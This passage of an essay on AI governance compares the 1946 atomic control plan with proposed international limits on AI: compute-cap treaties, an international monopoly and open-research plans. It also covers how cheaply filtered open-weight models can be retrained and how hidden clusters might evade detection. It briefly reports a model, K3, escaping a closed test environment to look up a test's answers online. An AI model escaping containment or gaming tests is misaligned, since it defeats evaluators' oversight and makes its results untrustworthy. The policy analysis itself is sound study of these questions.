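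A state without a separation plant would probably have needed one to three years to reverse denaturing. No comparable figure exists for a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted retraining that took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 to rent. This retraining used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The experiment therefore gives only a minimum cost of reversal for a small model, and that minimum is low for a government or a criminal gang. Reversal would still take some skill, and an attacker would have to find suitable text, which is easier for published biology than for secret work.

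Copying makes this problem worse. Once one person has restored a model's dangerous capabilities, they can send the restored model to everyone else, so the skill of the average attacker hardly matters. With denatured uranium, every kilogram has to be separated, and each state would need its own plant to do it.

Outsiders might notice a separation plant from its size and electricity supply, but they would have almost no chance of noticing a reversal, because two chips running overnight look like any other small job in a data centre.

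It is also hard to check that a developer has removed what it says it has. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a sample of fuel, but evaluators of a model have to rely on capability tests, which can miss an ability. Seeing the training data would help, but developers who release a model's weights usually do not release the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the formal definition of open source. O'Brien and colleagues did publish their data, so others can examine what they removed.

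The comparison fails most clearly on recall. Under its leases, the Authority could have stopped supplying a fuel that turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Moonshot had a similar power over K3.1 Pro for only 12 days, between offering the model through its own apps on 23 October and publishing the weights on 4 November. Until then, it could have withdrawn or retrained the model. Constantin writes that the earlier K3 drew scrutiny in August, after it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a test's answers online. Its weights had been public since July, so Moonshot could not recall them.

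A longer interval before release would give outside testers more time with a model while its developer could still change it. If they found a dangerous ability, the developer could filter the training data again, restrict access or keep the weights private. But no such delay would help with dangers that nobody recognises until years later. The Board expected to move its dividing line later, while the developer of an open-weight model has to draw it correctly before publication.

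## Plans to put dangerous AI work under international control

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an international limit on dangerous AI would have to take effect before or during training. Several groups have written plans for such a limit. They agree that rivalry between companies and states makes AI more dangerous, but disagree about whether the world should have one frontier developer, dozens or none.

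*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revisits the 1946 idea and considers an International Monopoly, in which a single international body develops the most advanced AI. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty under which nobody would train more powerful general models until doing so was safe. *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends "Plan A", in which many companies develop AI slowly and make all their research public.

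| | International Monopoly | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned for everyone | Advanced AI development outside the international body | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; research that leads towards superintelligence | Secret AI research; a race to superintelligence |
| Run jointly | Development of the most advanced AI | Chip tracking and inspection | No AI development |
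| Licensed | The supply of advanced chips | Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Further scaling, within agreed limits |
| Left free | Much of the programming and data analysis | Smaller training runs; most research on specific applications | Competition between companies that publish their research |
| Who moves the line | The international body, under a treaty | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The governments in the deal |
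| Sign of a violation | A frontier-scale cluster outside the body | An undeclared cluster or unapproved run | Unpublished research |

### One international developer

Emery-Xu and colleagues settle on the monopoly after finding fault with the alternatives. They think professional norms and national standards are too weak when a state could gain military power by ignoring them. A non-proliferation treaty has good precedents, but it leaves a few states free to race each other. A treaty limiting everyone would address more of the risk, but inspectors would have to check what each great power was doing with its computers, and great powers have not accepted such intrusion before.

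A monopoly would avoid the need for that check by taking away the means to do dangerous work. The 1946 Authority would have started by controlling uranium and thorium. Its AI counterpart might control the supply of advanced chips and track where they went. It might also keep its training methods secret. Programmers and data analysts could keep working in many countries, as long as nobody could create "transformative" AI (AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some part of society) without the international body.

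Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that monitoring is easier if states have no data centres capable of a prohibited training run. An inspector then only has to look for such data centres, whereas if states keep large data centres under a legal limit, the inspector has to find out whether each run is permitted. More generally, they argue that cheating takes longer to detect under rules that try to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power than under rules that forbid an easily identified class. The second kind of rule applies the Board's "red light" to computers. A frontier-scale cluster outside the international body would be hard to hide because of its power supply, and its owner could not excuse it by saying what it was used for.

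How much the monopoly reduces inspection depends on who owns the world's other large data centres. Companies and governments need them to run existing models, and an operator can switch many of them to training within days. If states keep these data centres, inspectors will still have to check the work done inside. If the international body takes them over, a country's banks, hospitals and perhaps its army will run their AI on machines that the body owns. The monopoly would therefore make inspection much less intrusive only by making countries depend on a foreign owner. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the monopoly might erode national sovereignty, and this dependence seems to be the main way it would do so.

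They also suggest that a monopoly in AI, unlike one in atomic energy, could partly sustain itself. If larger developers keep benefiting from their size, the United States and the European Union could pool their resources and get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying to catch up. The evidence from 2026 does not support this, since the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones. A pooled project might widen that gap, but it would have to widen it a great deal before rivals gave up.

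A lead would not prevent misuse either. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that if even modest AI could help someone develop a powerful biological weapon, staying at the frontier would not be enough, and the world would also need some form of verification. The monopoly would therefore mainly address racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verified limit or a non-proliferation treaty is the most feasible, and they do not claim to have shown that a monopoly is the best plan.

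### A ceiling on training

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not set up a joint AI developer. Companies could keep their data centres and go on running existing models, but they could not train much larger ones.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free, with no report |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report in advance, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
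| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a finished model | Forbidden |

The ceiling is a tenth of the European Union's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the ceiling slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. The separate limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 existing models above the ceiling. Their owners could still use them but could not change them much.

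Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to stand in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would cross the line by accident. The number also fits the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so they need

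10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days,

to reach the reporting line, and two years to reach the ceiling. A small undeclared cluster could break the first rule fairly easily but would need a lot of patience to break the second.

The treaty turns the red light into a legal presumption. If someone develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation, the other parties are to assume that the aim is superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The developer could not defend itself by saying the model was for weather forecasts. The other parties therefore do not have to prove the aim, which is reasonable when a government had a lawful way to ask for an exception and did not use it.

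Violations of the treaty's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit could be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find data centres with 100,000 such chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit in under 12 days, and one of 100 in about four months. Clusters too small to find reliably could therefore break the limit. To help with detection, the treaty includes a register of chips, control over new production, and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum for them and their families. These measures would help, and a programme of any size needs staff who might talk, but the clear evidence the Board hoped for would often depend on an informer.

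In declared data centres, inspectors would have to tell permitted running of models from forbidden training, the kind of judgement the Board had wanted to avoid. The treaty allows them cameras, power measurements, slow network links and repeat runs of the operator's declared work. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. That last rule is good because it makes the owner bear the consequences of uncertainty.

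The plan is weaker now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it. They considered monitoring manageable because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would also have to control the running of models, using more invasive methods. By November 2026, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. A treaty signed today that let everyone keep running the best existing models might therefore fail to restrict the most worrying activity.

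### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that better training methods would otherwise soon make the ceiling ineffective. If training efficiency triples each year, as they assume, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it legally in a week. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, this would happen in about two years and seven months.

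The restricted list covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Research on medical diagnosis, new materials or robots for particular jobs would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general AI abilities. An international office would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop.

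An unauthorised experiment would rarely be visible, and even if it were found, it would be weak proof of a violation. A method that trains a better medical model from less data may also train a better general model, so somebody has to judge what the researcher was likely to achieve. The proposed treaty includes interviews with researchers and monitoring of their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, which makes this more realistic than it sounds. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

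The list of approved methods is a clever way to detect restricted research. Inspectors would read the code of every training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a technique that wasn't on the list would be evidence that someone had done such research. Inspectors could recognise this evidence without asking about motives. However, they would catch only people who brought their ideas to a monitored facility.

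### Who moves the line, and who can block a search

The 1946 Board left open who should have the power to change its lists. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could act immediately in an emergency to change the training limits, the size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundary of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This procedure would be quick enough for a sudden discovery. It would probably work better for new dangers that frighten both countries than for a change that burdens one more than the other.

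The ceiling would need to be lowered almost immediately. After one year of sixfold gains, a developer could stay under the original ceiling and still match DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it would have ruled out.

The veto also applies to challenge inspections, in which a government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory. Baruch fought against a similar veto in 1946. The veto matters less in this treaty because a country with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort without the council's approval. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The final sanction between the two leading powers would therefore be the threat of force, as it would have been under Baruch's plan.

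### Open research and many companies

Plan A is meant to avoid two outcomes that Larsen and colleagues expect from the present race. Either humans lose control of superintelligent AI, or a handful of people keep control of it and use it to gain control of everyone else. An international monopoly might prevent the first outcome but cause the second. *AI 2040* therefore describes a world with several frontier developers and very few secrets. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and together they scale up slowly enough to delay superintelligence until 2040.

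The countries also enter what Larsen and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase echoes nuclear deterrence and implies that each side could destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal broke down. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that their monopoly's data centres could be built where any major power could hit them with conventional weapons.

If all lawful research is public, a secret project is a violation whatever its purpose, much as an unauthorised mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Public research might also make some secret work easier to notice, because other developers would know roughly what current methods can do with a given number of chips. A company whose models did much better would be expected to explain why.

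The same openness helps anyone who stays hidden. If published methods become six times as efficient in a year, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips can do what previously took 6,000, at no extra cost to its owner. Plan A would publish the same discoveries that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. The choice between them depends partly on whether governments could stop good ideas from spreading. If they could not, publication looks better, because a ban would leave the knowledge with those willing to break it. But if governments could contain the ideas, publishing them would shorten the time before a small, unwatched cluster became dangerous.

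Companies would also have to give up their most valuable secrets. Anthropic could no longer redact an outside assessment on the grounds that it might help other developers, since Plan A is partly meant to help others catch up. A company that is behind would have a clearer reason to accept this than the leader would.

Larsen and colleagues call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. This is a useful exercise, and it opens the plan to criticism that a list of principles would escape. But a coherent story shows only that success is imaginable. The story also starts the deal in 2029, which may be too late, since Larsen and colleagues think AI smarter than humans could arrive within one to ten years. They say they want something like the deal soon.

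### Other ways to divide the work

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which closely resembles the International Monopoly. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else but leave narrow AI unrestricted. A frontier training run anywhere else would be proof of a violation, though others would still have to detect it.

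*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) adopts the moratorium but does not build its plan around a joint laboratory. It borrows some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* adds a method of enforcement in which advanced hardware would report its computation directly to an international agency as well as to its owner. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. If the hardware were secure, these reports would reveal any forbidden run. But Scher and colleagues think current chips have too many weaknesses for remote monitoring, and expect better security to take perhaps two to five years to develop.

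The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would allow large training runs under supervision. A network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could halt development if the risk became unacceptable. A secret run would clearly violate the treaty, but auditors would have to judge whether a declared run was dangerous by relying on capability tests, which can miss dangerous capabilities.

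In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield combines four institutions: national regulation of large training runs, an international agency to monitor that regulation, an agreement on the spread of advanced chips, and a public-private project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training. The project resembles the 1946 Authority, except that China, the main rival, would be outside it. China would have no obvious reason to accept American-led runs as lawful while its own were treated as a danger signal.

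In 2023, Trager and others also proposed a system of certificates for countries. An international organisation would check whether a government properly supervises its civilian AI industry, and other countries could refuse goods made with AI from countries that failed. The violation would be poor supervision, which takes an audit to establish, so there would be no obvious warning sign. But states would give up much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues see promise in such arrangements for civilian AI, with aviation and shipping as models, but do not think they would stop a military race.

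### Too much power in one place

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that an international body with the world's only advanced AI would be very powerful. The body might seize power itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut out the rest. The researchers expect poorer countries in particular to be wary of trusting richer ones with such a body.

One of their replies is that the body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency in 1946 would have had no aircraft to deliver a bomb. This is much less reassuring for AI, because a model that can break into well-defended computer networks needs only a network connection to attack a distant enemy.

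Their technical reply is better. Training runs could require cryptographic keys from several powers, as some nuclear launch systems require two people. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own, which is a real argument for an international site. But the keys would control only training, so a faction that copied the finished weights could run them elsewhere without them.

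Scher and colleagues face a different version of the objection, because their treaty would concentrate chips and have governments keep track of researchers. They admit that a state could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away or impossible will not find that persuasive and will mainly see the surveillance. Plan A answers the objection most directly by having dozens of companies, though they would still depend on governments that could switch them off.

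### Secret projects

All these plans make successful cheating more dangerous, because everyone else has slowed down. A state that cheated on nuclear controls would still have had to build an arsenal. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a single successful violation in AI could make retaliation impossible. For any plan, they would ask how long a violation takes to discover, how long it takes to succeed, and whether other states could stop it after discovering it but before it succeeds.

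The gap between the last two is narrow in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a government that broke out openly could restart large training runs quickly. If the parties destroyed their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, far longer than the year or more of warning that the Board hoped for in 1946. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that the world could go on using the models it has. They are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to act would be enough. Hancock doubted in 1946 that the willingness to act would exist, and a chip register cannot create it, however it is designed.

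Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and, by their reading, find no case in which great powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. They point out that when states banned biological weapons, nuclear weapons had already made them look superfluous. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. That is a better precedent than the doubters allow, since battleships were central to military power. But battleships in a harbour were easy to count, and the treaty limited the size of existing fleets, not research into something new.

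### Fairness and lost benefits

A limit that stops others from catching up tends to favor whoever is ahead when it begins. If the limit is low enough to constrain the leader, it tends to help the others instead, and the leader may refuse it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think agreement would be easiest before any country gets far ahead, and warn that a cap could keep several rivals close together, each tempted to cheat.

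The training limits in the treaty would apply equally to every member, unlike the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the rest of the draft is less equal. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. A country without its own factories might therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing to build one. Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for this rule, which is that a country could build a chip industry as a member and then leave. Supporters of limits on uranium enrichment have made the same argument for decades to governments that resent those limits.

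The loss of benefits is harder to measure. Under the treaty, people would give up, possibly for decades, whatever more capable general models might have done for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this loss, and they believe the present course is dangerous enough that alignment research needs a long time to catch up. Their conclusion follows fairly easily if the 10 percent estimate is right and no milder measure would remove most of the risk. A reader who rejects either premise would have more reason to prefer Plan A's slower growth, or a monopoly that shared its results with all nations.

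### What governments have agreed by December 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. The closest thing to an official proposal is a joint statement that 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued on 21 September 2026, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

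Such an institution would use thresholds to separate dangerous work from safe work, but it would have no monopoly on the dangerous work. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting where states would decide what to do. The statement only asks states to explore the idea, and it does not say where the thresholds should be or forbid any kind of training.

The next day, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei told the UN that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Aguirre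 welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

The United States and China did make a smaller agreement that week. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Huizhong Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthrough, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about the kind of superintelligence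 that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 9 November six governments, including France and Canada, joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in a further declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The common framework could matter later, because states cannot agree on a capability threshold until they measure capabilities in the same way. The declaration does not settle what would happen to a model that did badly.

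Scher and colleagues would introduce their proposed treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel and shared test results fit that first stage, but they would fit the early years of a much weaker arrangement just as well, so they are poor evidence that governments are heading for a ban or a monopoly.

In the other agreement between the two leading powers, reached in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The commitment limits how armies use AI but not what AI either country can build. It would also be very hard to check, since a foreign observer who sees a missile land cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the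 target.
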